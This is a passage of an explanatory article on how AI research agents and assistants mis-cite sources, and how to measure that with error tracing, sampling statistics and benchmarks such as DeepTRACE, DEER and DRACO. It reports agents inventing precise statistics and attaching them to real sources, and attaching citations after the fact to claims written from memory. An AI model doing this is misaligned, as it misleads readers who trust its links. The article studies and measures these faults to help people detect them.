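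Citation recall in the final reports was 58.7% for AI-Q, 28.5% for MS-Agent and 7.1% for TrajectoryKit. The software traced the errors to these agents:

| Where the error began | AI-Q | MS-Agent | TrajectoryKit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator | 84.7% | 52.6% | 100% |
| Reporter | – | 47.4% | – |
| Researcher | 14.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Searcher | 0.4% | 0% | 0% |

AI-Q's orchestrator therefore caused most of the errors that readers would see, even though its researcher made mistakes more than twice as often. One reason is that many of the researcher's sentences never reach the report, while everything the orchestrator writes at the end does. The tracing rule also raises the orchestrator's share of the errors. If a note and the orchestrator's sentence based on it are both faulty, the software stops at the orchestrator and doesn't count the note. Fixing the orchestrator would probably remove fewer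 than 84.7% of the errors, because some would then be traced to faulty notes instead.

The type of error matters as much as its place. About 70% of the errors by AI-Q's orchestrator were citation faults, and the rest were hallucinations. In MS-Agent, 99% of the orchestrator's errors were citation faults. Some of these arose because the final report cited the system's internal notes by code numbers that mean nothing to a reader. Each note stores the addresses of its sources, so a short program could replace the codes with links. Such a program would not help TrajectoryKit, where 95% of the errors were hallucinations. Its orchestrator repeatedly attached invented, precise statistics to real sources that do not contain them.

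The researchers suspect that the strength of the model determines which type of error is most common, but they did not test this by running the same system with different models. They also left tables out of the analysis, so the rates apply only to running text.

### Errors that pass from one agent to the next

In AI-Q, 36 of the 236 errors that the software traced began before the orchestrator's step. These are harder to notice because the final sentence matches the notes. In one case, the search service's summary included a claim that a new US Space Force office would share tracking data through joint databases. The claim was not in any of the retrieved pages. The researcher repeated it with the addresses that came with the summary, and the orchestrator repeated it with links to real articles about the office.

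Rewriting can also hide an error. In the final report, the invented procedure for Google's cloud software had become a vague remark about scheduled limits, still linked to the official documentation. Because the remark left out the original commands, readers could not try them and find that they fail.

Commercial systems do not publish such detailed logs. Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, reconstructed the steps of five commercial agents from what their web pages display, and added an open-source agent from Salesforce. Their test set, DeepHalluBench, has 100 questions chosen to provoke errors, including 25 that have no answer, so the rates are higher than a typical user would see:

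| Agent | Claims no retrieved page supports | Claims with the wrong page cited | Planned steps built on an earlier error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 11.0% | 11.0% | 1.1% |
| OpenAI | 14.6% | 7.5% | 0.6% |
| Perplexity | 9.8% | 12.2% | 0.2% |
| Qwen | 11.5% | 11.4% | 1.8% |
| Grok | 15.1% | 12.6% | not visible |
| Salesforce | 10.6% | 21.4% | 0.9% |

The evidence for the claims in the middle column was in the log, but on a different page from the one cited. These claims are the easiest to repair, because software can search the retrieved pages and propose the right link. Claims in the preceding column need a new search or must be removed.

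Agents rarely based a planned step on an earlier error. But the errors that did start a chain of others often came early. For Gemini and OpenAI, more than 57% of them fell in the first third of the process. Zhan and colleagues identified these chains by checking whether a later claim followed from an earlier false one, which shows that the later error may have depended on the earlier one but doesn't prove that it did. A developer who can add only one check should still place it after the first round of notes, before the agent uses them to choose its next searches.

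They also found that agents neglect information that appears in only a few passages. Among highly relevant material, the agents ignored 83.6% of the small groups of similar passages and 74.4% of the large ones. This may favour relay pages. If ten sites repeat a survey's headline figure, those passages form a large group, while the survey's own note on who took part may appear only once.

### Testing whether the model used the page it cites

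A citation can support its claim and still be unfaithful if the model wrote the sentence from memory and then attached a document that agrees with it. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) call this post-rationalization in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*. In the published version (2025), they point out that the usual evaluations measure only whether the answer is correct and whether its citations support it.

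AI-Q provides a likely example. Its orchestrator wrote a sentence about Japanese consumers and food safety, but nothing it had received supported two parts of that sentence. The page it cited does discuss some of those points. The researchers who developed the tracing method suggest that the model already had this information, in which case the citation is partly correct by luck.

Wallat and colleagues found that up to 57% of citations were unfaithful in their experiment with Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that they ran in compressed form. That figure is a maximum, not the rate across all citations. Command R+ is also old, and results from one model are weak evidence of the rate in today's research agents. The experiment does show that a system's citations can score high for support even when many of them are post-rationalized.

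Someone with access to the logs and the system can test a particular citation in three ways:

| Test | Sign that the model used the page | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Check the order of events in the log | The page's text reached the model before it wrote the sentence | The model may have had the text and ignored it |
| Remove the page and run the system again | The claim disappears or changes | Another page, or the model's memory, may supply the same claim |
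| Change a detail in a saved copy and run it again | The answer repeats the changed detail | The model may reject a change that looks implausible |

In the remote-work example, the log is enough to show that the blog post wasn't the source, because the assistant found it only after writing the sentence. To test whether the figure came from the news story, the developer could change 62% to 58% in a saved copy and rerun the last step with everything else the same. If the new answer gives 58%, the figure came from the story. If it still gives 62% and cites the story, the figure came from somewhere else. A model's output varies between runs, so the developer should repeat both versions several times.

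These tests show how the system behaves when someone changes its input, which is enough for most repairs. They can't establish exactly what happened inside the model when it wrote the original sentence. If an assistant's answer stays the same when its sources change, it may also keep giving an old figure after the originator publishes a correction, and better searching will not help.

### Pages read but not cited

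Logs can also reveal sources that the answer should have credited. Strauss, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results*, examined 13,929 answers from March and April 2025. They came from LMArena, a site where users compare two models' answers to the same question. For each answer, the researchers calculated

*Attribution gap* = different pages listed in the search log − different pages cited

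They left out citations to pages that were not in the log. The results cover eleven versions of three model families:

| | OpenAI GPT-4o | Google Gemini | Perplexity Sonar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers | 5,272 | 2,394 | 6,263 |
| Pages in the log (median) | 2 | 4 | 10 |
| Pages cited (median) | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| Answers with no page in the log | 24% | 34% | 2% |
| Answers with no citation | 25% | 92% | 11% |
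| Estimated gap for a typical question | 0.18 pages | 3.04 pages | 3.12 pages |

The table is useful mainly as a warning about the measure. It can't show which assistant gives the most credit today, because newer systems have replaced all the ones listed.

Strauss and colleagues think OpenAI's logs probably listed little besides the pages that GPT-4o cited, which would explain why it seems to have credited almost everything it read. About 7% of its citations were to pages missing from its log, and a few trials in OpenAI's own interface showed far more visits than the logs did. A company can therefore close its measured attribution gap by disclosing fewer of the pages its system visited, without crediting any more sources.

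The gap can also be overestimated, because Strauss and colleagues treat every page in the log as relevant and read. A model may open a page that contains nothing useful and rightly not cite it. Gemini's 92% may also be partly due to Google returning citations as annotations separate from the text. A count of links in the text would miss these annotations if LMArena's records did not include them.

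Comparing models on the same questions reduces the effect of differences between questions. For every ten extra pages in the log, one version of Sonar added about two citations, and another added four or five. Versions from the same company differed much more than the company averages did, so a developer can change how much credit a system gives by changing its settings.

For a single answer, the content of the uncited pages matters more than their number. The developer should search them for the claim and check whether any come from its originator. If the log contains the statistical office's table but the answer cites a blog, the search worked and the system chose the wrong source to cite. If the table is missing, the developer has to improve the search first. Strauss and colleagues recommend that all companies record a permanent identifier and a relevance score for each retrieved page,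 which would let outsiders make the same comparison.

### What different repairs guarantee

| Repair | What it guarantees | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Citations to exact passages | The quoted words are in the source | Whether they support the whole claim, and who originated it |
| A record that links claims to evidence | A checker can go straight from a claim to the passages recorded for it | Whether the recorded links are right |
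| Copied extracts in place of summaries | The writer sees the source's own words | Missing context, and links lost in the final draft |
| An instruction to use only cited information | Nothing, though it may reduce uncited claims | Whether the citations are good enough |
| An instruction to prefer primary sources | Nothing, though it may lead to more originators | Whether the agent finds them and follows the instruction |

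Some interfaces, such as Anthropic's, cite exact passages and have the software, not the model, produce the quoted text. This rules out invented quotations, but it doesn't ensure that a quotation supports the claim, because the quotation can leave out part of the evidence, as Zhang and colleagues found with clinical guidelines. In a stricter design, the model selects its passages before it writes and then works only from those. This makes it harder to attach a source to a claim after writing it, although the model can still overstate what the passages contain.

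For published statistics, a query that fetches the number straight from the database, as in StatGPT, protects better against copying errors than any quotation.

In *From Fluent to Verifiable*, Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) argue that an ordinary log shows what an agent did but not which passage supports which claim. They propose that the agent build a graph of its sources, inferences and final claims as it works. The graph includes an extract, an address and a time for each source. Labelled links show whether one item supports, contradicts or refines another, or is a precondition for it. This graph covers the steps inside one agent, whereas the provenance graph of Zhang, Ives and Roth follows a statement from one website to another.

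Four measures would show how well such a record works:

- *Provenance coverage* = claims with a complete path back to a source ÷ all claims
- *Provenance soundness* = citations whose source supports the claim ÷ all citations
- *Contradiction transparency* = conflicts between sources that the report mentions ÷ all conflicts between its sources
- *Audit effort* = the average time an expert needs to verify a claim

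The third measure detects omissions that citation recall and precision both miss. A report can cite two studies in favour of a treatment, leave out another that found no effect, and still score 100% on both. But someone has to find all the conflicts before the third measure can be calculated.

Rasheed and colleagues illustrate the measures with an invented comparison in which the graph raises the first three to 100%, but they do not report a trial with real users. The graph also depends on the model to record its sources accurately. If a model writes a sentence from memory and then records a passage as its basis, the graph will show a derivation that never happened. The record still saves a checker time, because it shows which passage to read.

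*Copied extracts, and an instruction to use only cited information.* The researchers who traced AI-Q's errors tested these two repairs separately on 50 tasks. In one version, the orchestrator received the search extracts for the pages that the notes cited, in place of the notes themselves. In the other, it received one extra sentence telling it not to use information without a citation. The numbers after ± are standard errors, which indicate how much each average might vary by chance:

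| AI-Q version | Citation recall | Citation precision | Report quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.5% ± 3.9 | 87.6% ± 3.0 | 52.6 |
| Extracts in place of notes | 69.7% ± 4.1 | 94.1% ± 2.0 | 52.4 |
| Extra instruction | 69.6% ± 3.2 | 91.0% ± 2.3 | 52.6 |

Both repairs raised recall by about 5 points and precision by 3 to 7 points, without lowering the quality score. The gain in recall is barely larger than the standard errors, so chance could explain it, although the researchers call it substantial. All versions answered the same tasks, so a task-by-task comparison might have given a clearer result. The evidence that the extracts raised precision is somewhat stronger.

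The instruction did change the kind of error. Sentences without any citation fell from 48% to 13% of the orchestrator's errors, but citation faults as a whole fell only from 70% to 60%, so the share of other citation faults rose from 22% to 47%. Some sentences may have gained a link that doesn't fully support them, which is worse than a missing citation for a reader who trusts links. A developer who adds such an instruction should then check precision as well as recall.

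Both repairs are easy enough to try anyway. The extracts are the better choice when the notes are unreliable, as in AI-Q, where 70.8% of the researcher's sentences had an error but only 3.8% of the extracts did. They would help less in a system whose orchestrator receives good notes but loses the links itself.

*An instruction to prefer primary sources.* None of the repairs above sends an agent to the originator, but an instruction can at least tell it to look there. *DUET* (Gao, Pal and colleagues, 2026) describes software, released in October 2026, that writes detailed instructions of this kind automatically. The software lets an agent attempt a set of tasks, has a second agent grade the results, and rewrites the instructions of both in turn. For financial research, it started with no instructions and produced several pages. Under these instructions, the agent should prefer company filings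 and official releases. If a filing won't load, the agent should look for the same disclosure in a readable form, such as the company's press release. It may use a secondary source only if it can't retrieve a primary one, and it must then name that source and treat the figure as less certain. It should also list every figure with the page where it read it, and write only from that list.

Claude Opus 4.8 scored 96.5 out of 100 on financial questions with these instructions and 92.8 without them. The instructions also cover calculation, structure and proofreading, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from the preference for primary sources. A model judge scored the answers on seven qualities, including clarity and depth, and only some of these concern sources.

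Another result suggests that the score is a poor measure of sourcing. Gao and colleagues wrote deliberately bad instructions, which told the agent to answer from memory, speculate and leave out references. The score fell by only 1.7 points, to 91.1. A developer who wants to know whether the instruction helps an agent find more originators should therefore run the same questions with and without it, trace a sample of claims by hand, and compare how many citations lead to the originator or openly name the relay page.

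## Judging a whole report or system from a sample

A developer who repairs a research agent needs to know whether its citations have improved, and a reader of a report with 80 citations needs to know how far to trust it. Neither has time to check everything. Journalists who rated AI answers for BBC/EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) reported that a single answer could take several hours to rate. Developers and readers therefore have to choose what to check and work out how far the results apply to the rest.

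### Dividing the time

The checker should check every figure that a report's conclusion depends on. In an invented example, a report advises a town to buy electric buses. Each one costs £150,000 more than a diesel bus, saves £15,000 a year and lasts 14 years, so it pays for itself after 10 years. If it saved only £10,000 a year, it would need 15 years, which is longer than it lasts. The price difference, the yearly saving and the lifetime therefore all need tracing to their original sources. The report's figure for bus passengers in Oslo doesn't need tracing, because the advice would be the same without it.

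The checker should draw a random sample from the remaining claims. The simplest way is to number them and use a spreadsheet to pick. Picking by eye favours the opening pages, or claims that already look suspicious. The list should be of claims rather than links, since a list of links leaves out every claim without one. If a sampled page won't open, the checker should record that and not swap in an easier claim, because the claims that are hard to check may well be the ones with bad citations.

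The two results have to stay separate because the checker did not pick the deciding figures at random. Suppose the bus report has 80 claims, and one of the three deciding figures is wrong. The checker samples 30 of the other 77 claims and finds 3 errors, or 10%. The best estimate for the whole report is then 1 plus 10% of 77, or about 9 wrong claims.

### Why 95% per citation is not enough

If each citation has a probability *p* of being right, and errors are independent, the chance that all *n* citations are right is *pⁿ*:

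| Each citation is right | All 3 right | All 80 right | All 200 right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% of the time | 73% | 0.02% | almost never |
| 95% of the time | 86% | 1.7% | 0.004% |
| 99% of the time | 97% | 45% | 13% |
| 99.9% of the time | 99.7% | 92% | 82% |

An agent that gets 95% of its citations right will produce an 80-citation report with no citation errors less than 2% of the time. To do so half the time, it would need to get 99.1% right.

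Most readers can accept a few wrong citations about Oslo. The first column matters more to them because, even at 95% accuracy, there is a 14% chance that at least one of the three deciding figures is wrong.

Real errors tend to cluster, as Wu and colleagues' medical answers suggest, so more reports are flawless than the formula predicts. In the extreme case, 95 reports out of 100 would be perfect and the other five entirely wrong, but the average would still be four errors per 80 citations.

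### How much a sample can show

Suppose a checker tests 100 citations from a system and finds that 60 are supported. Another 100 would probably give a slightly different number. The Wilson interval, a standard formula that also works for small samples, gives the range of true rates that fit the result at the 95% level:

*(p + 1.92/n ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n + 0.96/n²)) ÷ (1 + 3.84/n)*

Here *p* is the share in the sample and *n* the number of checks. For 60 out of 100, the interval runs from 50% to 69%. A larger sample narrows it, but slowly:

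| Supported | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 12 of 20 | 39% to 78% |
| 30 of 50 | 46% to 72% |
| 60 of 100 | 50% to 69% |
| 240 of 400 | 55% to 65% |

Twenty checks are enough to tell a poor system from an excellent one, but comparing two similar systems takes far more. If a second system gets 68 out of 100, 8 points more than the first, the margin of error on that difference is about 13 points either way, so the first may well be just as good.

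Even if a checker finds no errors in a sample of 30 citations, nearly 10% of all the citations could still be wrong. If a share *e* of all citations is wrong, the chance of finding no errors in *n* checks is (1 − *e*)*ⁿ*, which is 5% when *n* is 30 and *e* is 9.5%. At that 5% level, the highest error rate that a clean sample allows is roughly 3 ÷ *n*, so the checker would need about 300 checks without an error to show that fewer than 1% of citations are wrong.

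These formulas apply to a system, which can produce citations indefinitely. A single report has a fixed number, so each check leaves fewer unchecked. If a random sample of 30 from a report's 80 citations contains no errors, the other 50 could still plausibly include up to six. If there were seven, the chance of finding none in the sample would be less than 5%.

### Correcting for a model judge's mistakes

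A model judge can check thousands of citations, but it passes some bad ones and fails some good ones. If people have checked a sample of its verdicts, the developer can correct for both mistakes:

*True share supported = (share the judge passes − share of bad citations it passes) ÷ (share of good citations it passes − share of bad citations it passes)*

Suppose the judge passes 60% of an agent's citations, and is known to pass 90% of good ones and 20% of bad ones. The true share of good citations is then (0.60 − 0.20) ÷ (0.90 − 0.20), or about 57%. If 57 of 100 citations are good, the judge passes about 51 of them and about 9 of the 43 bad ones, which gives the observed 60%.

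The correction is small here only because the judge's two kinds of mistake nearly cancel out. The same judge would overrate a bad system and underrate a good one. If it passed 30% of another agent's citations, the true share would be 14%, and if it passed 80%, the true share would be 86%.

The correction also widens the interval. If the 60% came from 100 citations, the range of 50% to 69% becomes 43% to 70%. The judge's error rates are uncertain too. If the 20% came from only 50 bad citations, the real rate could be anywhere from 11% to 33%, which alone could move the corrected estimate from 62% down to 47%. A developer with limited time for human checking should spend a good part of it on citations that people have found to be bad, since those show how often the judge accepts a bad citation.

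Published studies often report the correlation between the judge's verdicts and people's instead of the two error rates, but a correlation can't replace them. If exactly half of a set of citations are good, a lenient judge might pass 95% of the good ones and 35% of the bad ones, while a strict judge might pass 65% and 5%. Both have a correlation of 0.63 with the truth, but the estimated share of supported citations would be 65% with the lenient judge and 35% with the strict one.

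### Why citations from one report are not independent

Citations in the same report tend to succeed or fail together. An agent may misread one page and cite it six times, or the whole subject may have few openly accessible sources. Later sentences also build on earlier ones. *DEER* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark (standard test) for research agents, checks a sentence that has no citation of its own against the citations of the earlier sentences it depends on. One wrong citation near the start can make a whole chain of sentences fail.

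For a reader who samples at random from one report to judge that report, this does no harm. It matters to someone who wants to judge the system, because 100 citations from a few reports contain less information than 100 from many:

*Effective sample = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × r)*

Here *m* is the number of citations from each report, and *r* measures how alike those citations are, from 0 (no more alike than citations from different reports) to 1 (all succeed or fail together). If *r* is 0.1, checking 20 citations from each of five reports gives an effective sample of only 34, and the interval around 60% runs from 43% to 75%. Checking two citations from each of 50 reports gives an effective sample of 91, almost as good as 100 independent checks.

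A developer should sample a few citations from each of many reports, on many different questions. A reader who finds an error should check the other claims that cite the same page.

### The EBU and BBC study

For the BBC/EBU study, published in October 2025, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries tested the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages. They all asked the same 30 news questions, taken from real searches, such as "Who is the Pope?" and "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?" Some also asked their own questions, bringing the total to about 3,000 answers. The main results are based on 2,709 answers to the shared questions, from May and June 2025.

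The 271 journalists did not know which assistant had written an answer. They looked for problems of five kinds:

- *Accuracy*, including the accuracy of direct quotations
- *Sourcing*, meaning whether the sources provided support the claims
- *Opinion and fact*, and whether the answer keeps them apart
- *Editorialisation*, where the assistant adds a judgement that the broadcaster it cites did not make
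- *Context*, and whether there is enough of it for a reader who isn't an expert

For each, they recorded no issues, some issues or significant issues. An accuracy issue, for instance, was significant if it could materially mislead a reader. They found at least one significant issue in 45% of answers, and at least one issue of any size in 81%. Significant sourcing issues were the most common, at 31%, followed by accuracy at 20% and missing context at 14%.

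| Assistant | Any significant issue | Serious sourcing problem |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% |
| All four | 45% | 31% |
| All except Gemini | about 34% | 18% |

Gemini accounts for much of the headline result. It gave no direct link in 42% of its answers, and in 54% it made sourcing claims that were wrong or impossible to verify, such as "according to CBC News" above a list of links to other outlets. The test may have encouraged this, because every question began with an instruction to use the broadcaster's own sources where possible, which an ordinary user wouldn't write.

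Other features of the study could have made the rates too high or too low. The broadcasters have a stake in the result, since the EBU is pressing regulators to act against AI companies, and journalists could be strict with all four assistants even with the names hidden. On the other hand, reviewers rechecked every significant issue, but the study doesn't describe an equally thorough search for problems the journalists had missed. The broadcasters also lifted their blocks on AI crawlers for the test, which gave the assistants better access to their news than usual.

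If the 2,709 answers were independent, the 45% would have a margin of error of only about 2 points. But they cover just 30 questions, and some questions led to far more problems than others. Leaving sourcing aside, 48% of answers about whether Trump was starting a trade war had a significant issue, compared with 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. A different set of 30 questions could easily have changed the 45% by several points.

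The BBC had run a similar test on its own in December 2024. Between the two rounds, the share of answers in the BBC's sample with a significant issue fell from 51% of 362 to 37% of 237. This 14-point fall has a margin of error of about 8 points, or somewhat more after accounting for clustering, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The cause is less clear, because the questions changed and the BBC switched from mostly paid versions of the assistants to free ones.

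No one seems to have repeated the full study in the first half of 2026. The EBU (2025) said it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. But in July 2026, Advanced Television's report on an EBU event, *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026), still gave the figures from October 2025.

A newer British project, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, uses a different design. Full Fact, a fact-checking charity, asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks and rated the answers to 22 of them by hand. Its criteria include whether a chatbot's answers stay the same over time, which can't be measured by asking each question once. Many answers were reliable, but some gave outdated facts as current or applied one UK nation's rules to all four. These results can't show whether the BBC and EBU's 45% has gone up or down.

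### DeepTRACE

In *DeepTRACE* (2025, published at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026), Venkit, Zhou and colleagues developed an automated audit based on complaints from users of AI search. In August 2025, they put 303 questions to nine search products and research agents. There were 168 debate questions, such as why alternative energy can't replace fossil fuels, and 135 questions from experts in fields such as medicine and meteorology.

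The software splits each answer into statements and builds two grids, with a row for each statement and a column for each source. The first grid records which sources each statement cites. The second records which sources support it, according to GPT-5, whether or not the statement cites them. Comparing the grids gives most of the eight measures:

| Measure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| One-sided answers | Debate answers that argue only for or only against |
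| Overconfident answers | Debate answers that are one-sided and written in the most confident tone |
| Relevant statements | Statements that help to answer the question |
| Uncited sources | Listed sources that the text never cites |
| Unsupported statements | Relevant statements that no listed source supports |
| Source necessity | Listed sources needed to cover all the supported statements |
| Citation accuracy | Citations whose source supports the statement |
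| Citation thoroughness | Citations that are correct, out of all the correct ones the answer could have given |

In the researchers' example, an answer has seven citations and four are correct, so citation accuracy is 4/7, or 57%. The second grid contains ten matches between a statement and a source that supports it. The answer cites four of them, so citation thoroughness is 4/10.

Venkit and colleagues summarise citation accuracy as 40% to 80%. These are the results for the research agents and for GPT-5 with ordinary web search:

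| System | Statements per answer | Citations per statement | Citation accuracy | Unsupported statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 research agent | 141.6 | 1.4 | 79.1% | 12.5% |
| YouChat research agent | 52.7 | 0.8 | 72.3% | 74.6% |
| Copilot Think Deeper | 36.7 | 0.3 | 62.1% | 90.2% |
| Perplexity research agent | 30.1 | 0.2 | 58.0% | 97.5% |
| Gemini research agent | 23.9 | 0.2 | 50.3% | 53.6% |
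| GPT-5 with web search | 34.9 | 0.4 | 31.4% | 58.9% |

GPT-5 with web search falls below the stated range. Its lower end may come from Gemini, whose accuracy is 50.3% in the researchers' table but 40.3% in their text, or from the weakest of three older search products whose scores were between 40% and 68%.

The GPT-5 agent had the best result, an accuracy of 79.1%, but its average answer has nearly 200 citations, so a reader would still have to find about 40 bad ones.

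Some of the other figures are hard to reconcile. Perplexity's agent made about six citations per answer, and three or four were correct. But only 22.5% of its 30 statements per answer counted as relevant, and 97.5% of those had no support, which leaves about one relevant, supported statement in every six answers. Nearly all the correct citations would then have to belong to statements that GPT-5 had judged irrelevant. Averaging percentages over very different answers may explain part of this. In the GPT-5 agent's results, the scores for relevant statements, source necessity and citation thoroughness are all exactly 87.5%, and the score for unsupported statements is the remaining 12.5%. These measures count different things, so the match could be a copying error. The finding that many citations fail is more reliable than any single number in the table.

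The judge, GPT-5, adds more uncertainty. It made about 80,000 decisions on whether a source supported a claim, and its verdicts on a sample of 100 correlated at 0.62 with those of human annotators, which Venkit and colleagues call moderate agreement. They don't report how often GPT-5 wrongly found support or wrongly rejected it, so a reader can't correct the scores for these errors.

### Why published rates cannot be ranked against each other

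The similarity between DeepTRACE's 40% to 80% and the 39% to 77% that Onweller and colleagues found for 11 commercial models means little, because such percentages depend heavily on how they are counted. For example, an invented report has 100 claims, 80 of which have one link each. Of those links, 12 don't open, 51 lead to a page that supports the claim, and 17 lead to one that doesn't.

| How the researchers count | Calculation | Result |
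|---|---|---|
| Links that open | 51 ÷ 68 | 75% |
| All links | 51 ÷ 80 | 64% |
| All claims | 51 ÷ 100 | 51% |
| All claims, after matching 15 of the unlinked ones to links elsewhere in the report | 66 ÷ 100 | 66% |
| Whole reports with full support | 0 ÷ 1 | 0% |

All five are correct. Venkit and colleagues use the first method to measure citation accuracy, leaving out the roughly 15% of web addresses their software could not read.

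The share of answers that are fully supported also depends on how errors are distributed. If ten answers have ten citations each and ten of the hundred citations are wrong, citation accuracy is 90%, but the share of fully supported answers could be anywhere from 0%, if every answer has one error, to 90%, if all ten errors are in the same answer.

Five large tests make these choices differently:

| Test | Questions | What it scores | Claims without a citation | Judge |
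|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBC/EBU | 30 about the news | Whole answers | Part of the sourcing rating | Journalists |
| DeepTRACE | 303, for debate or from experts | Statements, sources and citations | Tested against every listed source | GPT-5 |
| DeepResearch Bench | 100 at PhD level | Effective citations and their accuracy | Left out | Automated |
| DEER | 50 based on an expert exam | Seven qualities, from 1 to 10 | Tested against citations in earlier sentences | GPT-5 mini for sources |
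| DRACO | 100 based on Perplexity users' requests | About 39 criteria per task | No claim-by-claim test | Gemini 3 Pro |

*DeepResearch Bench*, by Du, Xu and colleagues (2025), covers 22 fields and scores both the number of effective citations and their accuracy. Scoring both makes sense because an agent could otherwise reach 100% accuracy with one safe citation. But according to Han and colleagues, the benchmark checks only some of the claims that have a citation, so it misses sentences that an agent writes from memory without a citation.

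DEER was designed to catch such sentences. It tests them against earlier links, whereas Onweller and colleagues use the next link, so the same sentence can pass one test and fail the other. DEER still does not verify claims for which it finds no link in the report. Its score for the integrity of information combines several measures of claims and sources, so a score of 7.14 for OpenAI's research agent does not mean that 71% of the agent's citations were right.

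*DRACO* (2026) comes from Perplexity, which sells a research agent and ranks its own product first. The tasks started as requests to that product in September and October 2025. For each one, experts wrote criteria with positive or negative weights, and a system's score is the total weight of the criteria it meets divided by the largest possible total. The score depends heavily on which model is the judge:

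| System | Gemini 3 Pro as judge | GPT-5.2 as judge | Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity, using Claude Opus 4.6 | 70.5 | 50.4 | 75.5 |
| Perplexity, using Claude Opus 4.5 | 67.2 | 43.3 | 70.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 with search | 59.8 | 42.7 | 70.1 |
| Gemini research agent | 59.0 | 37.8 | 61.4 |
| OpenAI research agent (o3) | 52.1 | 31.7 | 49.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 46.7 | 31.9 | 58.7 |
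| OpenAI research agent (o4-mini) | 41.9 | 25.3 | 41.7 |

The first four places in the ranking are the same under every judge, but o3 and Claude Opus 4.5 swap places when Gemini is not the judge. *DRACO* still describes the ranking as stable. The Claude judge scored the two Claude models 10 to 12 points higher than the Gemini judge did, and Gemini's agent 2 points higher. It scored neither OpenAI agent higher. A judge may give higher scores to answers written in its own style, but the table can't prove that this is the reason.

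Perplexity had an interest in the result, but two of the researchers' choices made the test harder for Perplexity in particular. They sampled requests where users had been unhappy with an answer, and they sent a task back to its writers for revision if Perplexity's agent scored above 90%. Other choices may have helped Perplexity, since the tasks reflect what its own customers ask, and Claude took part without a research mode because Anthropic didn't offer one to developers. Perplexity's first place under all three judges is reasonable evidence that its agent did well on this kind of task, but its lead over the best rival ranges from 5 to 11 points depending on the judge.

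The published margins of 0.2 to 0.4 points include only the variation from repeated grading by the same judge, not the variation from which 100 tasks the researchers chose. If a system's scores had a standard deviation of 25 points across tasks, its average would have a margin of about 5 points.

Results are also hard to compare across studies because the studies tested systems from different times. Venkit and colleagues tested products from August 2025, *DRACO* includes models that did not exist then, and vendors have since replaced most of both. The safest comparison is between systems that answered the same questions in the same study and were graded by the same judge, though even then a gap of a few points may be due to chance.

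### Whether any benchmark scores citing the originator

None of the five traces each claim in a report to its originator. DeepTRACE treats a blog that copied a survey as supporting a claim as well as the survey does. Its source necessity score can favour the copy. If a statistics round-up supports two statements and the original survey supports only one of them, an answer that lists both pages scores 50%, because the round-up alone covers both statements. Dropping the survey would raise the score to 100%. DEER comes closer by scoring how reliable and varied the references are, but a reliable newspaper can still be a relay page.

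*DRACO* comes closest. On average, about five of the 39 criteria for a task concern citations to primary documents, and the best system scored 64.6% on them. But experts chose these documents in advance, so a report could cite all five and rely on relay pages for everything else. Some tasks also name the sources to use, such as official government documents and International Federation of Robotics data for a task on industrial robots in Saudi Arabia. A high score on such a task shows that an agent can follow directions to an originator, which is easier than working out who the originator is.

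In both the Tow Center's test with news excerpts and the IMF's test with growth figures, the original source is the correct answer, but neither test scored the citations in a report.

Anyone who needs to know how often a system links to the originator has to measure it, by adding one column to the sample. For each claim, the checker records whether the link leads to the originator, to a relay page that names the originator, or to a relay page that doesn't. If 14 of 40 links lead to the originator, the rate is 35%, with an interval from 22% to 50%. That interval is wide, but it is enough to show that the system links to the originator at most about half the time.
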